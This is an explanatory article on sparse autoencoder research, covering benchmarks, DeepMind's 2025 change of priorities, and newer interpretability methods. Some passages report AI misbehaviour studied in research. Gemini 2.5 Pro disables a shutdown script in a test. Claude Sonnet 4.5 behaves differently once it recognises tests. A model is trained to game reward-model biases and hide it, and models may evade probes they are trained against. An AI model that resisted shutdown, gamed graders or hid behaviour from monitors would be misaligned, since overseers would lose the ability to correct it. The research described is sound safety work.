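| Feature absorption | how often a general latent falls silent because a specific one has taken over |
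| RAVEL | whether swapping latent values can move Paris to Japan and leave its language French |
| Unlearning | whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of dangerous biology and little else |
| Spurious correlation removal | whether zeroing a few latents removes a misleading cue from a classifier, as in SHIFT |
| Targeted probe perturbation | whether zeroing the latents for one class harms only the classifier for that class |

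The team trained and released more than 200 autoencoders in seven designs, with 4,000 to 65,000 latents and an L0 from 20 to 1,000. They also scored Google's Gemma Scope autoencoders.

Gains on the usual proxy scores did not reliably carry over to the practical ones. On reconstruction at low L0, BatchTopK came first, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, a variant called p-annealing, and the original ReLU design. The order changed on other measures. Matryoshka led on five of the eight measures, p-annealing beat Gated on absorption, and ReLU was the best at classifying concepts with a single latent when its L0 was above 200.

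Larger dictionaries also reconstructed better and had more readable latents, but in most designs they got worse at isolating a concept in a small number of latents. This is probably because splitting and absorption spread a concept over so many latents that it remains after a researcher removes 20 of them. Matryoshka dictionaries were the exception, and generally got better at removing misleading cues as they grew.

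SAEBench was not designed to show whether autoencoders are worth using. Simpler methods beat autoencoders on several of its eight tasks, which the team kept to cover a range of abilities. Unlearning was hard to measure because Gemma 2 2B had the knowledge to answer only one of the available test sets. Marks and Nanda, who supervised the project, each had a stake in the method, but the paper describes the method's weaknesses more openly than most papers that propose a new design.

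### Testing the benchmark

In May 2026, David Chanin, who had co-written the benchmark and led the work on absorption, examined six of its evaluations to see whether their scores could be trusted. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) argues that a good measure should give the same autoencoder the same score twice, rise as an autoencoder trains, and match the correct answer where it is known.

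He first scored one Gemma Scope autoencoder five times, changing only the random seed. Scores for probing with five latents varied by at most 0.3% of their average. Scores for targeted probe perturbation, with 50 latents removed, varied by 23%, so if a researcher runs that test once on each of two autoencoders, the difference between the scores is mostly noise.

For the second check he used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, some arranged in families so that a child feature occurs only with its parent. He trained 35 autoencoders in five designs on this data and measured how well their directions matched those of the known features. Sparse probing scores tracked this match fairly well, with rank correlations of about 0.5 to 0.9 on the relevant tasks. Targeted probe perturbation, at its standard setting, had a correlation of about zero. Its correlation was higher on features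 that the autoencoders were too small to learn, where a sound measure should have had no correlation.

The spurious correlation removal measure failed more clearly. Chanin built a perfect autoencoder by copying in the true features, and it scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents removed, better autoencoders tended to score lower (the correlation between score and true quality was −0.64).

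He then tracked real autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B through training. With 500 latents removed, scores on both problematic measures fell as training went on, as if untrained autoencoders were better. He recommends against using either measure.

The other measures could tell apart designs that differ a lot. Newcomers more often compare small variations, so Chanin trained four versions of Matryoshka that differed in one setting, three times each. Only seven of 34 scores could distinguish differences between the versions from random variation between runs. Four of the seven were the old reconstruction scores that the benchmark was meant to improve on. Two came from a set of 113 probing datasets that Kantamneni and Engels had put together and that was later added to the benchmark. Chanin found this set the most reliable measure he tested. The original sparse probing test used five datasets.

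Most of the checks in Chanin's audit use one language model, and artificial features may be tidier than real ones. The audit still changes how to read the earlier ranking, because two of the five measures on which Matryoshka led in 2025 were spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. It doesn't affect Matryoshka's lead on absorption, which Chanin left out because it tests for one specific fault.

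## Google DeepMind's negative results and change of priorities

In April 2024 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind was still focused on scaling and studying sparse autoencoders, and nearly everything in its progress update was about the autoencoders themselves. The researchers worked on dead latents and on their software, and tried replacing the trained encoder with a slower search for the best latent values on each token. One short study used the latents to rebuild known steering directions, which improved steering in some cases but not others.

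Eleven months later, in a March 2025 post, the team announced that it was cutting back its work on sparse autoencoders, a method it had spent most of the previous year improving. The eight people who signed the post include Senthooran Rajamanoharan, first author of the Gated and JumpReLU papers, and several builders of Gemma Scope.

### A task chosen to favour the method

The team could not check its dictionaries against a language model's true features, because nobody has a list of them. Anyone who typed a sentence into Neuronpedia could see that the active latents did not quite fit their descriptions. But even a rough picture of a model might help people explain a strange failure, or detect a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were going to help with such problems one day, they should already make something new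 possible.

The Google DeepMind team wanted a task that they could score objectively, that other people cared about, and on which an autoencoder might have an advantage. They would have been encouraged even if the autoencoder had only come close to the ordinary methods, as long as it worked in a different way. They chose detecting harmful intent, which means using a model's activations to tell whether the user is asking for something harmful. The label depends only on the request, not on whether the model complies.

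The model was Gemma 2 9B IT, the chat version of Google's 9-billion-parameter open model, and the probes read its residual stream at layer 20. The harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. A second set of prompts tested whether the probes still worked out of distribution. It included another public collection of harmful requests, some of Google's own chat data, and a dataset of toxic-looking prompts that models often refuse by mistake.

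To make the task harder, the team included harmful prompts with jailbreaks, which are text meant to get past a model's refusals, and reserved certain jailbreaks for the out-of-distribution set. They also included harmless prompts that quoted harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count. A detector that relied on alarming words would misclassify these. The dataset had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples from the same sources, and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples.

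The team expected the autoencoder to do well because an ordinary probe can pick up accidental cues that hold in its training data but not elsewhere. If harmful intent is a simple combination of a few concepts, such as danger or violence, and each has its own latent, a probe restricted to a few latents should find those concepts and mostly avoid the accidental cues.

### What the probes could and could not detect

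The ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 out of distribution. AUROC is another name for the AUC used in the earlier comparisons, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

A probe that used a single autoencoder latent did much worse than the linear probe, and could not properly separate even the training prompts. The researchers then allowed between 2 and 50 latents. They chose these either by the difference in average value between harmful and harmless prompts or by a regression that penalises each extra latent, with similar results. With about 20 latents, the probe fitted the training data and worked on new prompts from the same sources. Out of distribution it was distinctly worse than the linear probe, although the team had predicted it would be better. The gap was small once the probe had five or more latents,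 but the linear probe also took almost no compute to train.

One possible explanation for the poor results was that the autoencoders had been trained on the wrong text. Gemma Scope's autoencoders for the chat model were trained on its activations on web text formatted as user prompts, and never on its own replies. The team therefore trained new autoencoders on real chats and fine-tuned existing ones on a smaller amount of chat data. Both approaches helped about equally, but closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. Resetting some of the latents to make room for chat concepts made no significant difference, and neither did adding the probes' training prompts to the autoencoders' training data.

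In another experiment, a linear probe received the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the real activation. The number of latents was not limited, so any loss in performance came from information missing from the reconstruction.

| | Training data | Held-out data, same sources | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of a linear probe on the real activation | 1.0 | 1.0 | about 0.999 |
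| Loss when it reads the Gemma Scope reconstruction | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Loss when it reads the chat-trained reconstruction | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

If these losses are in AUROC, like the other scores, a loss of 0.048 means the probe goes from misranking about one pair of prompts in a thousand to about one in twenty. The same reconstruction barely lowers the score on familiar data, probably because many cues separate the two training sources and a probe that loses one can use another. A researcher who tested the reconstruction only on the original sources would have concluded that nothing important was missing.

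Smith and colleagues were also surprised by how well the linear probe made what looked like a subtle judgement, and suggested that companies could use such probes as cheap monitors. They warned against extending the comparison, which covered one concept at one layer of one model, to every out-of-distribution task. But the result matched the wider study by Kantamneni and colleagues, and the safety organisation Apollo Research had just found the same ranking when using probes to detect deceptive behaviour.

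### The question-mark latent

The autoencoder did help the researchers find flaws in their data. In an early version of the experiment, they looked at the latents that best separated the Alpaca prompts from the HarmBench ones, and one of the best seemed to detect question marks. They then found that some Alpaca prompts were questions but every HarmBench prompt was an instruction, so a probe could have scored well by classifying questions as harmless. They also found other accidental differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and made the formatting of the two sets uniform.

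Smith and colleagues doubted that they would have noticed the problem using only linear probes, without reading the data. This complicates the main comparison because they cleaned the data before training any of the probes, so the linear probe benefited from the autoencoder's discovery. On the uncleaned data, it would presumably have learned to use the question marks too. However, Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar flaws with an ordinary probe, and Smith's team thought that approach would have worked here as well.

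This use does not require an autoencoder for the model a researcher cares about, because the flaw is in the data. The researcher could run a dataset through Gemma 2, find the latents that separate its classes, and then train something on a different, larger model.

### Counting latents by how often they fire

The same post criticised the usual way of reporting automated interpretability scores. Researchers sample latents at random and average their scores, so a latent that fires on half of all tokens counts no more than one that fires once in a million. Callum McDougall proposed weighting each latent's score s by its firing frequency f:

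weighted score = (f₁s₁ + f₂s₂ + … + fₙsₙ) / (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

Suppose a dictionary has 10,000 latents. Of these, 9,900 each fire on one token in 10,000 and score 0.9, while the other 100 each fire on half of all tokens and score 0.1. The plain average score is 0.89, but the average weighted by firing frequency is 0.12. On a typical token, about 51 latents are active and 50 of them are unreadable, so the weighted average better reflects what a researcher sees in a random piece of text.

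Such latents are a side effect of the training methods that the laboratories had developed in 2024. Both TopK and JumpReLU control L0, which is the sum of all the firing frequencies. One latent that fires on half of all tokens adds as much to L0 as 50 latents that each fire on 1%, so training has no reason to avoid the first arrangement. The team added a term that grows with the square of the frequency:

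penalty = f₁(1 + f₁/f₀) + f₂(1 + f₂/f₀) + … + fₙ(1 + fₙ/f₀)

With f₀ set to 0.1, the penalty is 0.5 × 6 = 3 for the single latent and 0.55 in total for the 50 rarer ones. This penalty removed most of the very frequent latents but slightly reduced reconstruction accuracy. The weighted scores tended to be better than those of ordinary JumpReLU, though Gated autoencoders did best at low L0.

The team was unsure whether this was progress. Some frequent latents may represent real directions that nobody has learned to interpret, and the penalty might split an uninterpretable latent into several rarer ones that are just as uninterpretable. A commenter independently raised the first worry and complained that the penalty was unprincipled. The researchers replied that they were sharing an idea, not recommending a better method. They would have tested it further if they had been continuing this work.

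### Four explanations for the failure

Smith and colleagues offer four possible reasons why the probes on latents did worse out of distribution:

1. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts. Even a perfect dictionary would then not help a probe limited to a few latents.
2. It may be a simple combination, but the latents may track the basic concepts too messily for a probe to recover it.
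3. The dictionary may lack some of the necessary directions, which forces the probe to approximate them with whatever latents it has.
4. The dictionary may represent accidental cues just as well as the real concepts, so that a limit on the number of latents does nothing to favour the real ones.

The team guessed that several of these explanations were true together. The worse performance on reconstructions suggests missing or damaged directions, and the question-mark latent clearly responds to an accidental cue. The idea that harmful intent is not a simple combination of latents is harder to judge. A linear probe trained on two sources worked well on others, which suggests that the concept is more than the labellers' taste. But a linear probe can add up hundreds of small contributions, so its success does not show that the concept is simple.

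The explanations also have different implications. If latents are messy or missing, better training might fix them. If accidental cues are the problem, a person would need to go through the latents and delete the misleading ones. The team had in effect already done this by cleaning the data, which helped both kinds of probe. If useful concepts are spread over very many latents even in a perfect dictionary, the method itself is poorly suited to the job.

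### What the team decided

The DeepMind team wrote that it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", meaning work on understanding and improving sparse autoencoders. It would keep them as one tool among others, and said that it did not consider them useless or think that everyone should stop working on them. But it thought that SAEs, along with transcoders and other relatives, were unlikely to transform interpretability, and it speculated that the field was somewhat over-invested in SAEs.

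The harmful-intent experiment was only part of the reason for the change of priorities. The team also cited negative results that other groups had reported on probing, unlearning and steering, and known faults such as absorption. The successes also supported the change, because few of them included a proper comparison with simpler methods, and those that did mostly involved narrow or contrived tasks, such as recognising a regular expression (a pattern for searching text). Smith and colleagues argued that if sparse autoencoders were a real leap forward, it should not be so hard to find good uses for them.

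Drawing a conclusion from many weak results is reasonable, though the DeepMind team admitted that it is awkward. A single failure may only mean that the task was a bad fit for sparse autoencoders, and a single success may be cherry-picked. Even several successes might not justify the resources needed to train the autoencoders.

The team advised people who kept working on sparse autoencoders to spend less effort improving the curve of accuracy against L0. Instead, they suggested picking a known fault, working out its cause, fixing it and checking that it has gone, and gave Matryoshka autoencoders as a promising example. They also asked for autoencoders that need less compute. Researchers who are no longer trying to find the model's own concepts can accept a slightly worse dictionary if it takes much less compute. A LessWrong moderator highlighted the post, praising it for reporting negative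 results and not overstating their implications.

### Whether it was a fair contest

Several readers thought the experiment had tested the method on the wrong task. One commenter pointed out that the team had started from a human concept and looked for it inside the model, and that a linear probe is close to ideal for this when there is clean labelled data. The latents are computed from the activation and contain less information, so a probe on them is at a disadvantage. The commenter suggested that the model might track a concept very similar to harmful intent but not identical to it, "schmarmful" intent, which agrees with the labels 98% of the time. The autoencoder might have found that concept exactly and still done worse than the linear probe. A fairer test would use the latents to predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse.

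The handicap matters less than it seems. Smith and colleagues knew that a probe on latents has fewer options, and they never expected it to win on familiar data. They bet that having fewer options would help on unfamiliar data, and it did not. The possibility that the model uses a slightly different concept is a more serious problem, because the experiment does not rule it out. Neel Nanda argued on practical grounds that people need to detect harmful intent, so if linear probes find it and autoencoders don't, that counts against autoencoders, whether the model lacks the concept or the dictionary is bad. He would have accepted a result that was only slightly worse.

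Tom McGrath of the interpretability company Goodfire defended the method's original appeal in an exchange on X. He was excited about unsupervised learning (learning without labels) because he saw it as the only way to find out something new. Nanda replied that finding the unexpected was still a promising use, but that people had originally hoped for crisp concepts and a complete breakdown of the activations, and the team had tested those much larger claims.

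Samuel Marks, who had led the work on sparse feature circuits, disagreed that the experiment tested sparse autoencoders. He argued that even a flawless dictionary might not yield probes that generalise better. In his view, the team had tested whether classifiers work better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and the failure of that claim counted against interpretability in general more than against autoencoders. He would have trusted an experiment in which a person reads the latents and decides which ones the probe may use, as in his SHIFT method.

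He drew a similar lesson from the simple baselines that kept matching sparse autoencoders. When a simple method does as well, the autoencoder's success is less impressive than it looked, and problems that need interpretability at all are rarer than people thought. Marks did not count a linear probe as interpretability if people use it only to classify and nobody looks at the direction it finds. Arthur Conmy, one of the post's authors, had already lowered his expectations of interpretability as a whole and moved most of his work elsewhere.

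By the end of the exchange, Marks and Nanda mostly agreed about sparse autoencoders. Marks agreed with a commenter who classed them with clustering algorithms, which sort data into groups without labels. On this view, such methods are good for a first look but often draw boundaries in odd places, and researchers replace them with methods that use labels once they have a hypothesis. Marks said he had always used sparse autoencoders that way, but conceded that many people had hoped to use them to list everything a model represents, and had reason to change their minds. He and Nanda still differed about what interpretability is for. Marks attributed only about 35% of its expected value to discovering problems nobody had anticipated, and most of the rest to the kind of problem he had designed SHIFT for.

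Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) later developed this reconciliation into a position paper for ICML, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They argue that the negative and positive results don't conflict, because the negative ones mostly concern acting on known concepts and the positive ones discovering unknown ones. This defends the method by claiming less for it. Sparse autoencoders must still be shown to work better for discovery than linear probes or a careful reading of the data, which can also turn up surprises.

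One commenter recalled a 2023 MATS project that compared ways of finding directions in a model. Difference-in-means worked well for both classifying and steering. The project left out sparse autoencoders because they were only just appearing, and its results ended up as a single figure in another paper. When the rush began, people in MATS therefore already knew some of the simple methods that outperformed autoencoders in 2025.

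### The pragmatic programme

In March 2025 the team planned to work next on model diffing, models deliberately trained to deceive, and reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Model diffing compares two versions of a model, for instance before and after extra training, to find out what changed.

Nanda's expectations of the whole field had also changed. The summary of his July interview with Wiblin on the *80,000 Hours* podcast described a shift from "low chance of incredibly big deal" to "high chance of medium big deal".

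Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, set out the team's new approach. The team had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks and now wanted to solve problems that matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. It recommended starting each project from such a problem and finding a "proxy task", something measurable on today's models that would show progress towards solving it. It also recommended trying the simplest methods first, such as rewriting the prompt or reading the chain of thought, and building something complicated only when those fail. The team still welcomed open-ended exploration, but tried to stop after about two weeks and check whether it had found anything it could test.

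The team used sparse autoencoders as a cautionary example. It now thought it had made serious tactical mistakes in 2024 by guiding its work by the curve of reconstruction against sparsity. Perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful, but nobody could say what a slightly smaller error meant for any practical task. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the next day, Nanda said he had not learned much in the first half of 2024. The team learned far more once it asked what the technique was good for. Sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations for behaviour nobody understood, but worse than probes and steering directions when the researcher already knew which concept to look for.

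The team's favourite example came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic measured a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour in its tests, but the model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted the difference between the activations for two prompts, one suggesting a test and one suggesting a real user, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did not beat this simple direction, although in 2024 Google's team would have expected them to make it easier to steer against such an abstract concept. The team thought it unlikely that the direction itself had made the model misbehave.

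A project on Google's own Gemini 2.5 Pro moved even further from the methods of 2024. In a test environment, the model was solving maths problems when a message warned that it was about to be shut down, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers investigated by reading its chain of thought and did not need to examine its activations. The chain of thought suggested that the model was caught between instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When the researchers added a line to the prompt saying that the shutdown took priority, the model complied every time.

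Reasoning models are harder to study with the older tools because a sparse autoencoder or a circuit describes the computation behind one token, while a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens, choosing each partly at random, and each choice affects the ones after it. In a companion post, Google DeepMind described a way to study the written text directly. Researchers rerun the model many times from just before a sentence in its reasoning, and many times from just after it. If 40 of 100 runs reach the right answer from the earlier point and 85 of 100 from the later one, the sentence raised the chance of success by 45 percentage points, so it is worth studying. Model diffing, which compares a model before and after training, showed that training for reasoning mostly changed when a model uses habits such as backtracking, since the original model could already do these things if prompted.

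Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, cited DeepMind's change of priorities as evidence against interpretability research. He thanked Nanda for being open about it ("Most people pivot quietly") but wrote that the outcome had been entirely foreseeable. He had left interpretability out of his own 2021 list of research problems because he doubted it. He blamed a culture of "genius worship", especially around Chris Olah, the Anthropic co-founder who shaped much of the early work. Many readers indicated that they disagreed. The evidence supports part of his criticism. Sparse autoencoders fell short of the larger hopes for them, and Marks's reading of the baselines suggests that interpretability matters on fewer tasks than its enthusiasts believed. But the March experiment tested only one kind of method, and the DeepMind team continued to study the insides of models with probes and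 steering.

### The case for ambition

Other critics thought the team had given up too much. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected that the most important discoveries seldom come with a plan for their use, and asked readers to imagine Darwin trying to predict how the theory of evolution would change the world before he had invented it. Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the March post, answered that most progress comes from modest improvements. The team accepted in its post that some people should follow their curiosity, but said its members disagreed about how many. It thought too many already did, because that kind of work appeals to the people who enter the field.

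The fullest reply to the pragmatic post came four days later, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). Leo Gao, first author of OpenAI's study of TopK autoencoders, wrote it in a personal capacity and argued for pursuing complete understanding. He compared this to fixing software with a debugger, which shows a programmer everything at once and often reveals that several assumptions were wrong, instead of printing out a few values at a time and guessing. He also argued that AGI will probably look very different from current models, and that people who know why a safety method works can better predict when it will stop working.

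Gao also disputed that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers could replace a model's activations with values predicted from written explanations and measure how much worse the model gets, or disable everything outside a claimed circuit and see whether the behaviour survives. All existing methods score exactly zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so there is plenty of room to improve. He pointed to OpenAI's recent work on models trained to have sparse connections, where half a dozen attention channels and neurons can explain behaviour about as complicated as indirect object identification. The 2022 circuit for that task needed more than two dozen whole attention heads. Gao acknowledged that the comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI's team trained new models to be easy to read, while the earlier circuit came from an unmodified GPT-2 Small.

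His measure would have revealed the weakness that the reconstruction curve did not show, because a dictionary with unreadable latents could not pass a test based on written explanations. But he keeps the old ambition and looks for other ways to achieve it, so his programme is not really a defence of the 2024 work on dictionaries.

A commenter asked what "full" understanding could mean, since a capable model contains more detail about the world than one person can hold. Answering even a single question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere else in the model. If researchers settle for decent arguments short of proof, the commenter could not see how the ambitious approach differs from the pragmatic one.

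Another commenter gave a reason to want more than easily obtained signals. If developers train a model against a probe that detects bad behaviour, the model may keep the behaviour in a form the probe can't detect. A deeper understanding would let them find and fix the cause. This seems to me the strongest argument for Gao's position, though it depends on developers gaining that understanding in time.

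As a compromise, *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a post from later that month, proposed training an AI assistant to predict a model's behaviour from its activations, while forcing the information through a short list of concepts that people can read. The post kept the sparse list only so that people could inspect it, and did not claim that it recovers the model's own features.

### A larger release after the retreat

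In the same month as this debate, the team published by far its largest set of sparse autoencoders. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of 19 December, reports that the project stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as the first Gemma Scope, and trained over a trillion parameters. The suite covers every layer of the five sizes of Gemma 3, in both base and chat versions. Each layer has autoencoders at the same three places as in the first suite, and now transcoders as well. Other models span several layers, for tracing computations spread across them.

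*Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), describes using several of the fixes from the March post. The team took each autoencoder trained on a base model and continued training it on the chat model's real replies to user prompts, which had worked as well as starting again and took less compute. They also added a penalty on very frequent latents, despite the earlier doubts about it, and used Matryoshka training to reduce absorption.

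The team built this large suite soon after stepping back from sparse autoencoder research. The technical paper attributes the decision to a surge of work by other people, who were using sparse autoencoders to study why models behave as they do and to trace circuits. Few of them could have trained a full set themselves, so a single release can serve many small groups. The company's announcement presents the suite as a microscope that lets researchers see what models are thinking about, while Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team's own forum post three days later, repeats that fundamental research on such tools is no longer a priority and expresses hope that the community will find them useful anyway. The team also planned to move McDougall's ARENA exercises over to the new suite.

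## Later uses, and the methods that took over

Google DeepMind released its second suite because other people were still finding uses for sparse autoencoders, many of them exploratory. After the negative results of 2025, the method worked best for researchers who wanted to learn what a text or a model contained without looking for a particular concept. Meanwhile, several researchers from the rush were building replacements, and by late 2026 a few researchers doubted that neurons had ever been as tangled as was commonly assumed.

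### Finding concepts nobody had listed

In their position paper for ICML, Peng, Movva and colleagues sort tasks by whether the concept is the input or the output. Probing and steering tests start with a named concept, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. In a discovery task, the researcher starts with only a question, such as what makes people click on a headline, and looks for a concept that answers it.

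Anyone who can name a concept can label some examples or write a prompt, and in the 2025 tests either usually worked better than latents. A researcher who can't name the concept needs a list of candidates that is short enough to search and precise enough to be useful. Anthropic's circuit-tracing work had relied on such precision. After Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", a latent for "rabbit" was active, although the model wrote that word only at the end of the next line. If the latent had fired on animals in general, researchers could not have told from it whether the model was planning its rhyme.

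Errors also matter less in discovery. A latent that misses some headlines about protests is a poor detector, but it can still lead a researcher to suspect that protest attracts clicks. The researcher can then label the headlines for protest directly and test the idea on those labels, without using the latent. This catches false leads, but it can't reveal a concept that has no latent in the dictionary.

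Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, turned the idea into a procedure:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, much like an activation, that represents a whole passage.
2. Select the latents whose values best predict some outcome, such as clicks.
3. Have a language model describe each selected latent from the texts that activate it. A description such as "mentions being surprised or shocked" becomes a hypothesis about what drives the outcome.

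The dictionary for news headlines included latents for protests, "how to" questions and cats. The one for speeches in the US Congress had latents for price-gouging and for complaints that Congress was doing nothing. It also had one for people named Katie or Kathryn, so the selection step matters.

Movva and colleagues compared the procedure with several alternatives, including topic models, short word sequences and asking a language model for ideas. On synthetic data, where they knew the right answers, its F1 score was at least 0.06 higher than the baselines'. On real data it produced twice as many statistically significant findings and used a tenth to a hundredth of the compute of recent methods built on language models. Human raters also found its hypotheses more helpful. Most of the success stories of 2024 had no such comparison. However, a gain of 0.06 is modest, and the same two people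 led both this experiment and the position paper that cites it.

Searching through many candidates also risks false discoveries. If a researcher tests 1,000 latents that have nothing to do with clicks at the usual 5% threshold, about 50 will look significant by chance. The economics paper *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) generates many hypotheses and runs formal statistical tests on all of them. It uses a dictionary trained on outside text, so the data under study play no part in forming the candidates.

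Lewis Smith and Neel Nanda, who both signed Google DeepMind's March 2025 post, supervised one such project themselves. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* treats latents as tags on each text. The team collected several models' answers to the opening prompts of 1,000 conversations and looked for tags that appeared more often in some models' answers than in others'. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was more careful than the other models to state its assumptions. Peng, Movva and colleagues also cite a group that used latents to examine the human preference ratings that developers use to train chat models. The group found that raters often favoured toxic answers and tended to reject answers that emphasised environmental sustainability. Developers can respond to such findings by repairing the data.

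Much of the newer work is unrelated to AI safety. Biologists have trained sparse autoencoders on models of proteins and found latents that predict properties such as stability at high temperatures. *From Knots to Knobs* (2026) applies the method to collaborative filtering, which recommends items to a user based on the choices of similar users. The survey that counted 66 language studies in 2026 excluded biology, so the total number of studies was larger.

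### The model with a hidden objective

In 2025 a team at Anthropic led by Samuel Marks posed a discovery problem that mattered for safety. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a hidden objective and asked auditors to identify the objective. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the team built the model.

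The hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, the automatic graders that score a model's answers during training. The model first learned from text that included made-up documents about a fictional University of Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly shared, such as liking chocolate in recipes and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. To succeed, an auditor had to discover that the model was deliberately exploiting flaws it had learned about in its graders, not just notice symptoms such as odd recipes.

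Interpretability researchers at Anthropic found a latent for reward-model bias just before the middle layer of this model. It was often active on the token that introduces the assistant's reply. But whether the latent existed depended on the text used to train the sparse autoencoder. When Trenton Bricken and others at Anthropic gave the audit to AI agents, the agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the made-up documents and failed with one that was not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that an autoencoder trained on the documents may be little more than a complicated search engine for them. An auditor who has the documents could simply search them, which weakens the audit as evidence that sparse autoencoders are useful.

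Autoencoders also give auditors too much to read. An autoencoder with an L0 of 50 has about 50 active latents on each token, so a 300-token reply produces about 15,000 values, many of them related to syntax or particular words. In June 2026 Anthropic published a possible solution from its Fellows Program, which supports researchers on AI safety projects. Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson averaged the residual stream over all the tokens in one turn of a conversation and trained an autoencoder on the averages. With the same L0, the reply then produces only about 50 values.

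They tried the turn-averaged autoencoder on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. In one example, a user asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9, and the assistant answered 95 instead of 88. An ordinary autoencoder's strongest latents were about digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged one's strongest latent was about wrong answers to number puzzles.

The team then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to compare the two kinds of autoencoder. Given only a turn's latents, Claude picked the matching turn from ten options 74% of the time with the turn-averaged autoencoder and 95% of the time with the ordinary one, whose latents often revealed particular words. When asked which latents described a turn more completely, Claude chose the turn-averaged ones 77% of the time. These results are preliminary, and an auditor would also want to know whether the latents show anything that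 a language model would miss by reading the conversation.

### Splitting the weights

Lee Sharkey, whose December 2022 report started this line of work, was among those who left it. According to agarriga, Sharkey's group gave up on sparse autoencoders for theoretical reasons to do with how transformers represent concepts, and took up weight decomposition.

Where a sparse autoencoder splits activations, weight decomposition splits the model's weights, the fixed numbers that do the computing. The aim is to write a weight matrix as a sum of simpler pieces:

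W = W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₙ

The pieces must add up to the original matrix, and the model should need only a few of them on any one input. For example, a matrix that doubles the first number of an activation and triples the second splits into a doubling piece and a tripling piece. On the activation (1, 0), the tripling piece contributes nothing, so a researcher can delete it without changing the output.

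Weight decomposition is attractive because each piece is part of the model's own machinery, which addresses Lewis Smith's complaint that latents do not explain how a model works. But this may not make the method more useful in practice, and agarriga, who still favours sparse autoencoders, does not describe a task on which weight decomposition beat them.

### An autoencoder that writes sentences

On 7 May 2026, Anthropic published the natural language autoencoder, a method that uses an autoencoder without a dictionary of features. Kit Fraser-Taliente invented it while he was in the Anthropic Fellows Program. One of its three lead authors was Subhash Kantamneni, who was by then at Anthropic and had earlier led the probing study that did much to end the rush.

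Its middle layer is a piece of text. One language model, the verbalizer, receives an activation x in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. A second model, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation:

text = V(x)

x̂ = R(text)

L = ‖x − x̂‖²

To train the verbalizer on open models, the team has it write several descriptions of each activation. The reconstructor turns each description back into an activation, and the verbalizer learns to favour the descriptions with the smallest reconstruction error, which is the same error that a sparse autoencoder minimises. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations more accurately from the descriptions.

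This loss does not require the text to make sense to people, because the two models could in principle develop a private code. When the team started from unmodified copies of the target model, the descriptions were nonsense. They then first trained both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and added a penalty to keep the verbalizer close to ordinary language. The summaries alone let the reconstructor explain 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations, and further training raised this to between 60% and 80%. When the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs or translated them into French, the accuracy fell only slightly, which is good evidence that the reconstructor relied on the ordinary meaning of the text.

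Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped the team investigate why an early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Well before the model switched languages, the descriptions suggested that it took the user to be a Russian speaker writing in English. The team suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question but not the answer, and found them when they looked. A dictionary could have contained a latent for Russian, but a researcher would still have had to pick it out and infer that it concerned the user.

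Researchers can also edit a description and convert it back into an activation. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete the "grab it" couplet, the team replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the description. They converted the original and edited descriptions into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then wrote "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". This worked about half the time.

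For the most direct comparison with sparse autoencoders, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reused the model with the hidden objective. They trained both kinds of autoencoder at the same layer, on ordinary text that did not mention the imaginary Oxford study. They then gave a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent different combinations of tools, and counted a win if the agent's report showed that the model knew about its graders' biases.

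| Tools available to the agent | What happened |
|---|---|
| Natural language autoencoder, no training data | could find the root cause |
| Natural language autoencoder, search of all the training data | won more often than with search alone |
| Sparse autoencoder, with or without training data | no reliable improvement |
| Search of the first-stage text only | did well alone; the natural language autoencoder added nothing |

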